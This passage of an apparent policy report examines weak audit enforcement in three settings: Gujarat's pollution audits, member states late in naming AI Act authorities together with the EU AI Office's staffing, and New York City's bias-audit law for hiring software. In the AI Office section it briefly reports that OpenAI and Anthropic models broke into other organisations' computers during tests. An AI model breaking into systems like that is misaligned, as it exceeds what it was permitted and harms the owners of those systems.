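These findings suggest that the Board was not reading the reports carefully, but they don't show that the auditors had gone back to lying. A mismatch can come from measuring on different days, and the sample included power stations and refineries, which are much larger than the plants in the experiment. CAG also found that the Board was short of staff. In 2018 the state abolished 223 of the Board's 728 posts, and by March 2021, 17% of the remaining technical posts were vacant. The Board collected about 2.1 pollution samples per permit in 2007–08 and 0.8 in 2019–20.

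Software can assign auditors at almost no cost, but back-checks need people in the field every year. CAG's assessment of the scheme does not mention back-checks. Even if they continue, the Board needs staff to act on what the auditors find. The Board increasingly lacked that capacity, even as the reform addressed the auditors' incentives.

Parts of the reform have also spread to national law. India's Environment Audit Rules, which took effect in August 2025 according to Enviliance's *India Publishes Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to Certify Third-Party Auditors*, set standards for private environmental auditors. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that the rules assign auditors at random and bar them from auditing firms with which they have financial or family ties. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules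 2025* argues that India still needs repeat audits by regulators and a pooled fee, so that companies do not pay their auditors directly. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* criticizes the rules because a government official's report overrides a private auditor's when the two conflict. This could protect the public when an auditor is dishonest, but it could also let an official overrule an honest audit.

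### Where the result might not hold

The researchers warn in their published article that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries. But J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, says it is reasonable to assume that similar reforms, adapted to local institutions, would produce similar results in other audit markets. Most such markets do have the same conflict of interest, but several features of Gujarat made it easier to fix there.

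The old system was very bad, which left a lot to improve. Where most audits are already honest, the same reform would remove fewer false passes for about the same money. In their report to 3ie, Duflo and colleagues expect the reform to matter less even for Gujarat's most polluting class of plants, because the Board visits those plants more often and the colleges that audit them probably care more about their reputation and less about winning business.

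Pollution is also easier to measure than many things auditors examine. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same instruments and procedures, and the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. But pollution changes from day to day, so one mismatch between an auditor's reading and a back-check proves little. The bonus scheme dealt with this by averaging many readings for each auditor and keeping the differences in pay moderate.

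Back-checks are harder to interpret when the audit is a matter of judgement, such as whether a company manages its risks well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are false, and a back-check would contradict 90% of the false reports but also 20% of the honest ones, because experts disagree. If the authority back-checked all 1,000, it would contradict 90 false reports and 180 honest ones, so two-thirds of the reports it contradicted would be honest. A heavy penalty would be unfair, and a bonus for agreement might teach auditors to write whatever they expect the back-checker to say. Random assignment and a fixed fee would still remove the auditor's reason to please the client, but the authority would find it harder to tell whether the auditor had done the work.

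The number of auditors matters too. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, more than enough volunteers for the assigned work, and a separate group of colleges to do the back-checks. A small pool of auditors is a difficulty for proposals to change how AI auditors are paid. In a field with three specialist firms, a random draw would always give a company one of the same three. One of the other two would probably do the back-check, and each firm would know that a firm it criticised this year might check its work the next. An authority also could not easily remove a dishonest firm, because it would lose a third of its auditors.

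A shortage of back-checkers also makes bribery easier. Duflo and colleagues point out that when back-checks are rare, each one counts for more in judging an auditor, and the auditor has fewer people to bribe. They therefore prefer fairly frequent back-checks with moderate penalties to rare ones with severe penalties, even though the two could deter equally well in theory.

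## The EU AI Act and its missing national authorities

The European Union's AI Act relies on the 27 member states to check most AI systems sold in Europe. Each state had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would do this. According to ot.gr, a Greek news site relaying a report by Politico, sixteen states still had not finished in November 2026, and six of those had not chosen any authority, so nobody there yet had the job of checking.

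### Who enforces what

The Act treats AI models and AI systems separately. A *general-purpose AI model*, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, can perform many tasks and serve as the basis of many products. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises the companies that provide these models. An *AI system* is a working product, such as a program that ranks job applicants. National authorities supervise most AI systems. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid model and reports researchers' concern that leaving so much enforcement to national authorities could make it uneven.

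In 2026 an amendment known as the AI Omnibus gave the AI Office responsibility for some AI systems as well. The table shows the resulting division of responsibility, based on Marcelin's briefing and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

| Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A chatbot that the model's own provider builds on it | AI Office, under the Omnibus |
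| An AI system inside a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office, under the Omnibus |
| A hiring program that another company builds on the model | National authority |
| A bank's system for scoring loan applicants | National authority, possibly the financial regulator |

The heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* AI systems, in areas such as hiring, education, healthcare and law enforcement. Each state needs two kinds of authority to supervise them. A *notifying authority* approves and monitors notified bodies, the kind of certifier that examined PIP's implants. A *market surveillance authority* checks systems already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the authority can demand a provider's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties, and anyone can complain to it. A state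 with several market surveillance authorities must make one of them the *single point of contact* for the Commission, other states and the public.

Article 70 of the Act requires states to give both kinds of authority adequate money, staff and technical resources. The market surveillance authority matters more for most high-risk systems, because few of them go to a notified body. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the national appointments, explains that outside assessment applies to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need a certifier under other EU laws. The maker of a hiring program assesses its own product. If its country has no market surveillance authority, no public body there is responsible for checking that assessment.

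### Fifteen months past the deadline

On 25 June 2025, less than six weeks before the deadline, a senior Commission official wrote to remind every member state's government of it. The letter, the European Commission's *National implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), asked for a list of authorities, the national rules on fines, and a report on whether the authorities had enough money and staff. It also asked any state without a finished law to explain what might delay the law, so the Commission evidently expected some to be late.

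*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a study of the appointment of national authorities, found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline.

| Date | Progress among the 27 states |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | 7 had a supervisor on the Commission's list |
| March 2026 | 8 had a contact point on the Commission's list |
| June 2026 | 9 had named both kinds of authority, 12 had made partial progress, 6 had named neither |
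| November 2026 | 11 had made a final decision, 10 a provisional one, 6 none |

The September figure comes from ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025), which lists Belgium, France, Germany and Italy among the late states. The June figures come from the Future of Life Institute. The number of final decisions in November is the total number of member states minus the sixteen late ones.

These counts do not all measure the same thing. The Commission's list understated progress in some countries. Denmark's law took effect on the day of the deadline and Finland's in January 2026, but neither country had a contact point on the list in April 2026. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a survey of 72 national bodies, also found authorities in national law that the Commission's websites did not yet show. The Commission's list did include Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, but marked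 their decisions as not yet final. The Future of Life Institute counts Hungary as finished because of a 2025 government decree, while Politico's report puts it among the six states with no authority.

Even with these uncertainties, the failure is easy to notice, because a missing authority leaves a gap in a public list.

Some of the Act's rules already need enforcing. A ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, and that national authorities and the AI Office share the enforcement. The AI Office's complaint tool covers only systems within the Office's remit, so in a country with no authority, the victim of a small company's "nudification" app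 would have to go to court or hope that another country's regulator took up the case.

### Slow laws, short budgets and unwilling governments

Many of the late states had picked a regulator but not finished the law that would give it powers. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, but an existing agency may need a national law before it can investigate companies and fine them. Luxembourg's bill dates from December 2024 and was still a draft in June 2026. The Netherlands published its draft, with ten supervising authorities, in April 2026. In June 2026, Poland's lower house passed a bill that would create a new commission, but the upper house had not yet voted.

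Parliaments explain only part of the delay. Technology's Legal Edge dates the draft German bill naming the Federal Network Agency as the main regulator to 11 September 2025, which was already after the deadline. The federal cabinet approved a version in February 2026, and both chambers of parliament still had to pass it. Ireland acted faster because it used a statutory instrument, a regulation that a minister can sign. But Denmark's parliament passed a full law in time, which suggests that other governments could have met the deadline if they had started earlier or treated the law as more urgent.

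Four countries, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria and Croatia, had no authority in either June or November. Belgium's coalition parties had already picked the telecoms regulator in their coalition agreement. Austria had already set up an AI Service Desk at its broadcasting and telecoms regulator, and in a 2023 plan the government expected the desk to become the market surveillance authority. Austria therefore had staff working on the AI Act without the legal power to enforce it, which is a capacity failure even if the staff are good.

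Member states are also short of money and skilled staff. PYMNTS's *EU Member States Face Funding Shortages to Enforce AI Act* quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, as saying in May 2025 that "most member states are almost broke". He added that they struggle to fund even their data protection agencies and lose AI specialists to companies that pay far more. Without such specialists, he argued, regulators can't understand what companies tell them.

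An earlier task under the Act supports the idea that cost matters. States had until November 2024 to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, and by June 2026 all 27 had done so. Bulgaria listed nine bodies, including its ombudsman, and Spain listed 22 (Euronews, 2025). This mostly meant naming institutions that already existed, whereas appointing a market surveillance authority means giving a body new powers, new duties and, if the state follows Article 70, a budget.

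But a lack of money doesn't explain which states were late. Cyprus, Lithuania and Malta had appointed their authorities by June 2026, while Austria and Belgium, which are larger and richer, had not. An appointment also doesn't show that a state has solved its capacity problem. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications. A state can appoint one official at almost no cost, and the Commission would have to rely on the state's report on staff and money to know whether that official can examine an AI system.

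Some governments may not want a strong regulator. Hungary passed a law allowing the police to use facial recognition to monitor Pride events, a use that legal experts say the AI Act prohibits, according to Biometric Update's *Digital rights groups urge EU to implement AI Act according to schedule*. An effective authority there would have to confront the government that appoints it. Hungary's 2025 decree made a government minister the market surveillance authority, although the Commission says these authorities should be independent and impartial.

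Even a government with nothing to hide gains little by appointing its authorities early. The government pays for the regulator, but some of the people the regulator protects live in other member states, much as a flag state's ship inspections protect other countries' beaches. In 2025 governments also had reason to think the rules would change. Companies and politicians were asking the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in June that she did not rule out postponing parts of it. Thirty-one digital rights groups complained that governments were becoming more hesitant because the Commission wasn't responding to late states.

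The Commission also missed its deadline for guidance on high-risk systems. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* reports that the two bodies writing technical standards for the Act missed a deadline in autumn 2025 too and were aiming for the end of 2026. Without standards or guidance, a national regulator would have found it hard to say what a compliant system looks like.

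No single cause fits all the evidence. Slow legislation is probably the immediate problem in most of the ten states with provisional decisions. It is a weaker explanation for the six states with no decision, although one of them, Slovakia, had a draft law by June that named a regulator. The shortage of money and specialists will matter more once the authorities exist and have to examine AI systems.

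### What the Commission can do to a late state

The Commission can open an *infringement procedure* against a member state that breaks EU law. It first sends a letter of formal notice and gives the state two months to respond. If the response is unsatisfactory, it can issue a formal demand to comply, called a reasoned opinion, and then take the state to the EU's Court of Justice. On its web page about the authorities, the Commission warns that it "may launch a formal infringement procedure" against states that miss the deadline. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to start formal proceedings in a letter that Politico reported in November 2026.

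The Commission does use this power over missing authorities, but it can take years. On 19 November 2026 it opened cases against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland over a law on products linked to deforestation. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that the states should have named the authorities by 30 December 2023. Bulgaria had covered every product except rubber, while the other three had failed to appoint authorities, to notify the Commission of them, or both. The Commission opened the cases almost three years after that deadline. At the same pace, it would open cases over AI authorities in the middle of 2028.

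The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission. The EU had repeatedly postponed the main duties in the deforestation law, so the missing authorities had little to enforce. But it has now postponed the high-risk duties in the AI Act as well. The Commission also needed these governments' votes to pass the Omnibus, which may have made it reluctant to sue them.

An infringement case is also easier to prove against a country that has no authority than against one whose authority is weak. It is easy to check whether Belgium has appointed a regulator. To prove that a regulator's resources are inadequate, the Commission would have to show how many specialists the work requires, and the Act doesn't specify a number.

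### Ireland and the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) shows what can happen when national authorities exist but the largest cases all go to one of them. Since 2018 a *one-stop shop* has given each cross-border case to a lead authority, normally the one in the country where the company has its main European base. Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok have theirs in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) led most cases against large technology firms. The DPC's budget grew from about €7.5 million in 2017 to about €23 million in 2022, a year in which Meta's revenue was more than $110 billion.

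Critics complained that the DPC was slow. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that it had left 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to it unresolved. Some also suspected that it had little incentive to act, because the companies bring Ireland jobs and tax revenue. In its defence, the DPC has imposed large fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta in 2023, the largest under the GDPR up to then, and €530 million on TikTok in 2025.

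However, the DPC had not proposed to fine Meta in the 2023 case, which concerned transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. A lead authority must show its draft decision to the other national authorities involved. If they object and the lead authority doesn't accept their objections, the European Data Protection Board, made up of all the national authorities, settles the dispute. The Board instructed the DPC to fine Meta. In 2021 it had also made the DPC reconsider a proposed WhatsApp fine of €30 million to €50 million, and the final fine was €225 million.

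In these reviews, regulators whose countries did not host the companies checked the DPC's draft decisions. The reviews suggest that the DPC was too lenient, although regulators can disagree in good faith about the right size of a fine, and no authority objected to the draft decision on TikTok. The reviews could not make the DPC work faster, because the other authorities had nothing to review until it had written a draft. In 2025 the EU therefore adopted a further regulation, which sets time limits for cross-border investigations from 2027. A time limit puts pressure on an authority that has been stalling, but an authority short of investigators may meet the limit by investigating less thoroughly.

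The AI Act has no one-stop shop, so a national authority can act against a system sold in its own country wherever the provider is based, and one slow regulator can't hold up the other 26. But the European AI Board, the states' joint body under the Act, is weaker than its data protection counterpart. Marcelin reports that the Board's tasks are limited to advice and coordination, so it cannot order a lenient authority to impose a fine.

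### Moving supervision to Brussels

The AI Omnibus makes the AI Office the regulator of many products from the companies that Ireland supervises under the GDPR. When Google or Meta builds a chatbot on its own model, the AI Office now supervises both the model and the chatbot. This makes technical sense, because the chatbot's behaviour depends heavily on the model. Supervision of the largest providers also no longer depends on whether one state has appointed a competent regulator or wants to keep them as employers.

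The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring programs, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already cover. The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to whether standards and certifiers were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), which argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says Brussels mainly gained time.

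The extra time helps regulators that are hiring. It also means most of the late states will face no consequences for the delay, since their authorities can still be in place before the main duties begin. States that prepared on time may have paid for staff who had less to do than expected. Governments may reasonably take the next deadline less seriously.

Moving a duty to Brussels helps only if the AI Office has the staff to carry it out. The unit that supervises the most capable models had 36 staff when the Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting, gives 37. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office,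 according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the two units together have 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, which would bring them to about 111. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people for these two units. Lawfare cites Pour Demain, a think tank that campaigns for full enforcement, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. These targets are rough judgements, but the planned staff would fall well short of both.

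The AI Office has trouble with hiring as well as funding. Transformer puts its funding at €46.5 million, less than half of the £100 million with which the United Kingdom started its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. The EU's rigid pay scales also make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The office's unit for the most capable models had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The official appointed in January 2026 has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, tportal reports. Zenner described some of the same hiring problems in the member states.

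### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office started using its powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or the 29th according to Mondaq. In one set, it asked model developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models in use. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks.

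In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports, citing Bloomberg's sources, that by December the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

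Thirty-six people can send questions to 30 companies, but checking the answers takes much more work. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, several AI safety groups and researchers point out that the most demanding duties on model providers depend on what the providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests. The AI Office is better placed to do this than Japan's trade ministry was in the Toshiba case, because it can demand access to a model, run its own evaluation, and fine a company for a misleading answer. But to use these powers, it needs people who can tell when an answer is misleading.

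The AI Office also has its own reasons to hold back. According to the European Commission, the office's job includes promoting European AI as well as regulating it, a double role like the Japanese ministry's. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests. A national regulator would face this pressure too, probably with less power to resist it. But where the AI Office alone is responsible, no national authority can step in if the Commission decides that a case would do too much damage to trade.

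### The case for national regulators

A specialist in AI models may know little about the fields that use them. Ireland assigned enforcement of the AI Act to 15 existing bodies, including its central bank, its health products regulator, its railway regulator and the office that surveys ships. Ireland's Department of Enterprise (2025) argued that new regulatory work should go to bodies that already have the relevant expertise and responsibilities. If a bank's AI system turned down too many loan applicants from one district, the central bank would already know the bank and the lending rules. An official in Brussels would have to learn about both, perhaps in an unfamiliar language. People who think a system has treated them unfairly are also more likely to complain to a regulator in their own country.

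Most governments have made a similar choice. Cabas Arráiz examined 30 European countries, including three outside the EU, and found that 67% spread enforcement across existing regulators, while 27% gave it mainly to one body. The model's popularity doesn't show that it works better, since extending an existing regulator's duties is cheaper than building a new one.

The model also spreads scarce specialists thinly. If each of the 27 states hired only five people who could examine an advanced AI system, they would need 135, nearly as many as the AI Office employs for all its work. In a country with 15 regulators, such as Ireland, most regulators would still have no specialist. Ireland planned to set up a National AI Office by August 2026 to coordinate its regulators, which could also let them share expertise.

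States can get some expertise from the EU. The Commission has a scientific panel of independent experts who can advise the AI Office and, on request, national market surveillance authorities. A banking regulator could judge whether a lender had broken the law while the panel explained how the lender's model worked. National authorities can also propose joint investigations with the Commission. But a state must appoint a market surveillance authority before it can get the panel's advice.

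## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Unlike the late EU states, New York City already had an agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, to enforce its AI law when the law took effect. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. But few employers seem to have published audits, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, concluded that the department was enforcing the law ineffectively.

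### What employers must do

The City Council passed the law in November 2021. The mayor neither approved nor vetoed it, according to the certificate attached to the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021). CIO Dive reports that the department proposed a rule to fill in the details in September 2022, revised it in December and changed it again after a second public hearing. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

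The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Examples include a program that scores CVs or rates recorded interviews. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, describes three duties:

1. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias every year.
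2. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit on its website.
3. The employer must tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to request another selection process or an accommodation.

The department can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a violation lasting a year would cost about $550,000, which could deter many employers if they expected the department to find violations.

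The city's rule bars auditors who helped develop, sell or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But either company can still pay the auditor, and the company that wants a good result usually chooses the auditor.

### The impact ratio

The auditor's main task is to compare how often the tool favours people from different groups. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so a ratio of 1 means that the group's rate equals the highest. The city requires ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women, but not for age or disability.

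Suppose a tool screens 600 men and 400 women in a year, with these invented results:

| Period | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 90 of 300 (30%) | 54 of 200 (27%) | 0.90 |
| July to December | 90 of 300 (30%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Whole year | 180 of 600 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 |

Over the whole year, the women's ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The tool would have had to select 120 women instead of 84 to match the men's rate. US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This is only a rule of thumb, because small samples or real differences in qualifications can also produce a low ratio.

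The result depends heavily on which data the auditor uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an academic study of AI auditing, notes that an audit can leave out particular periods if the published summary discloses this. An audit of January to June alone would give 0.90, while the full year gives 0.70. The rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

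Some tools give scores instead of selecting people. For these, the auditor calculates what share of each group scored above the median for the whole sample. If 54% of men and 44% of women did, the women's ratio would be about 0.81. But an employer that interviews only the top 5% could still end up with almost no women, because the calculation doesn't measure how far above the median anyone scored.

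Once the auditor has chosen the data, the arithmetic is simple enough to automate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their audit firm, Eticas, built to do this. They list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they encountered. A back-check of a hiring audit would therefore need the employer's records as well as the published ratios.

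### Where the duty can lapse

Before anyone hires an auditor, the employer decides whether the law covers its tool. Under the department's rule, a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on its output alone
- gives its output more weight than any other criterion
- uses its output to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors

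Suppose an employer gives a tool's score 37% of the weight in a hiring decision, an interview 33% and experience 30%. The law covers the tool because its score counts most. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer covers the tool, even though many of the same applicants will probably be rejected. Outsiders rarely know these weights, and a recruiter who reads the score before the interview may give it more influence than its official weight.

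Employers make the first decision about whether the law applies to them, and they have the most to gain from deciding that it doesn't. An employer that decides this publishes no audit and sends no notices, and it does not have to tell the department or justify its decision.

Oversight can also fail after an honest audit, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio and does not require an employer to fix or abandon a tool with a low one. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

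Publishing a ratio of 0.70 could attract lawsuits and bad press, so an employer that expects a low ratio might switch to a fairer tool. But the employer might instead reduce the score's official weight in hiring until the law no longer applies, or publish nothing and hope nobody asks. In Gujarat, changing who chose and paid the auditors greatly reduced false passes, but a similar reform in New York would not affect employers that never commission an audit.

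### Early studies of compliance

Soon after enforcement began, 155 student investigators checked whether 391 employers were complying with the law. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice for candidates. The investigators searched as a job applicant would, and the study concludes that the information was often hard to find or use.

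The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The study uses the term "null compliance" for cases like these, where an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have posted one.

Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could be because most hiring tools really do have ratios that high or, as the study suggests, because employers with worse ratios used their discretion not to post them.

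Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors and other practitioners for *Auditing Work*. They report that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of the software it covered so much that most companies thought the law didn't apply to them. Auditors had great difficulty getting data from the employers and vendors who were supposed to be their clients. Practitioners disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and people calling themselves auditors offered quite different services.

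Both studies describe the law's early days, so the number of posted audits may have changed since. The interviews are better evidence of how the system worked than of how common each problem was, because people who agree to discuss a new law may not be typical of those working under it.

### The Comptroller's back-check

The State Comptroller's auditors examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. They interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, made test complaints and repeated a review that the department had already done. Timko and Schmidt describe these steps in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both work for DCI, a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits.

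In that review, the department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly.

The 17 potential violations do not show that half the companies broke the law, because several may belong to one company and some might turn out not to be violations. But even if only six were real, the department would have missed at least five.

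The choice of companies also limited what the department could learn. It took all 32 from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with posted audits. The department could therefore check whether those audits were adequate, but not whether other employers were illegally failing to post one.

Lack of expertise explains part of the department's poor result. In the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its head at the time told a City Council committee that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues". She added that the administration that enacted the law had given the department no new resources to make up for this.

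But the department had its own "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews and could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical advice. According to DLA Piper, the state auditors found that it had used neither when deciding whether companies might have broken the law. Checking whether a summary is on a website takes little expertise, although the office might not have settled every hard question about statistics.

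The department had weak incentives to enforce the law. The work was outside its usual duties and came with no money, and hardly anyone was complaining. Staff who spent a week on a hiring audit had less time for other laws they understood better. Unlike a classification society or a notified body, though, the department did not depend on fees from the employers it reviewed.

### Relying on complaints

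The department mostly waited for complaints before investigating, a common approach when an agency has too few staff to inspect everyone. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), writing about how the US Congress supervises agencies, compared this approach to waiting for fire alarms instead of sending police patrols. Relying on complaints takes the authority little effort and can direct it to the cases that people care about most.

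A complaint system works only if people know when something has gone wrong. Delivery workers can compare their pay with the hours they worked, but a rejected job applicant usually learns only that someone else got the job. Applicants cannot see how the tool scored others, and they can infer very little about its impact ratio from their own rejections.

The notices were supposed to tell applicants about the tool, but an employer that ignores the law sends none, so its applicants may never learn that software assessed them. This makes it harder for applicants to complain about an employer that ignores the whole law than about one that follows part of it.

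Even people who tried to complain often failed. The state auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's information and complaints line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls were sent to the wrong place instead of the department. According to Timko and Schmidt, one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The department's website also gave no clear instructions for such complaints.

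Most of the test calls did not appear in the system as complaints about hiring tools. The department also kept incomplete records of what complaints were about and how it had resolved them. If 40 people had phoned with valid complaints and their calls had been handled like the test calls, about ten complaints would have reached the department, and the official total would have greatly understated the problem.

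National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department received very few complaints and never checked whether its intake process was working. Mayuga had mentioned the small number of complaints in June 2025 while describing her "education-first approach". But complaints could be few because employers were complying, or because applicants didn't know about violations or couldn't report them.

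The state auditors tried other ways of finding cases, searching federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for companies that make or use hiring tools. The department already had the power to follow such leads without waiting for an applicant to complain, but it rarely did. It also did not routinely track when companies' yearly audits were due, which would have been an easy way to find lapsed ones.

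### The department's reply

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training and records, closer reviews of bias audits, and more use of the technology office. It also agreed to monitor compliance with the yearly audit requirement, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools.

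However, the department would not study why it received so few complaints or set up processes to look for violations that nobody had complained about. It said it might review some of the 17 potential violations in the Comptroller's report but would not investigate them all. Nobody has therefore established how many of them were real, and the department has no good way to test its claim that violations are not widespread.

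The department may not carry out every recommendation it accepts. In a separate 2023 audit, the Comptroller recommended changes to how the city's own agencies manage AI. By April 2026, the city had only partly carried them out and still relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used, according to City & State (2026).

### Enforcement in 2026

The department became larger and more aggressive in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), a warning to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani planned to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, an increase of about 16%. In September the department announced a new Research and Analytics Division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, with an initial budget of $4 million.

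This division could give the department expertise it lacked under Mayuga. But its staff will work on everything the department enforces, including prices, subscriptions and delivery workers' pay. WilmerHale expects the division to focus on large technology firms, while many users of hiring tools are ordinary employers.

On 1 October the department, the city's Commission on Human Rights and its Taxi and Limousine Commission issued a joint statement on AI. In it they wrote that an organisation "cannot avoid responsibility for violations of law because of reliance on an algorithm", according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). This could help when an employer blames its software for discrimination. It does not change which tools need an audit, so an employer can still argue that its tool does not need one.

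WilmerHale lists Local Law 144 among the laws on algorithms that the department enforces, but cites no case under it. The large actions it describes involve other laws. In September, DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million over alleged violations of delivery workers' rights. The settlement also requires a monitoring system that lets workers send information about their trips directly to the department, which can then look for patterns without waiting for a formal complaint. Job applicants seem to have no similar system, and they have much less information to send.

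Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic tools and automated hiring tools affect employees. The study would help enforcement most if it established how many employers use these tools and how much weight they give the results.

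### Which explanation fits

The narrow definition and the employer's discretion probably explain much of the shortage of published audits. This explanation fits the low numbers in *Null Compliance* and the practitioners' accounts in *Auditing Work*. Better-trained officials would not help when an employer's tool really falls outside the definition. To cover such tools, the Council would have to change the law or the department would have to write a broader rule.

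The department's lack of expertise and its failure to use the help it had explain the problems among the 32 companies better than the definition does. These companies had already posted audits, and although some may have done so voluntarily as a precaution, most presumably thought the law applied to them. A regulator that waits for complaints and reviews audits badly also makes it safer for employers to interpret the definition in their own favour.

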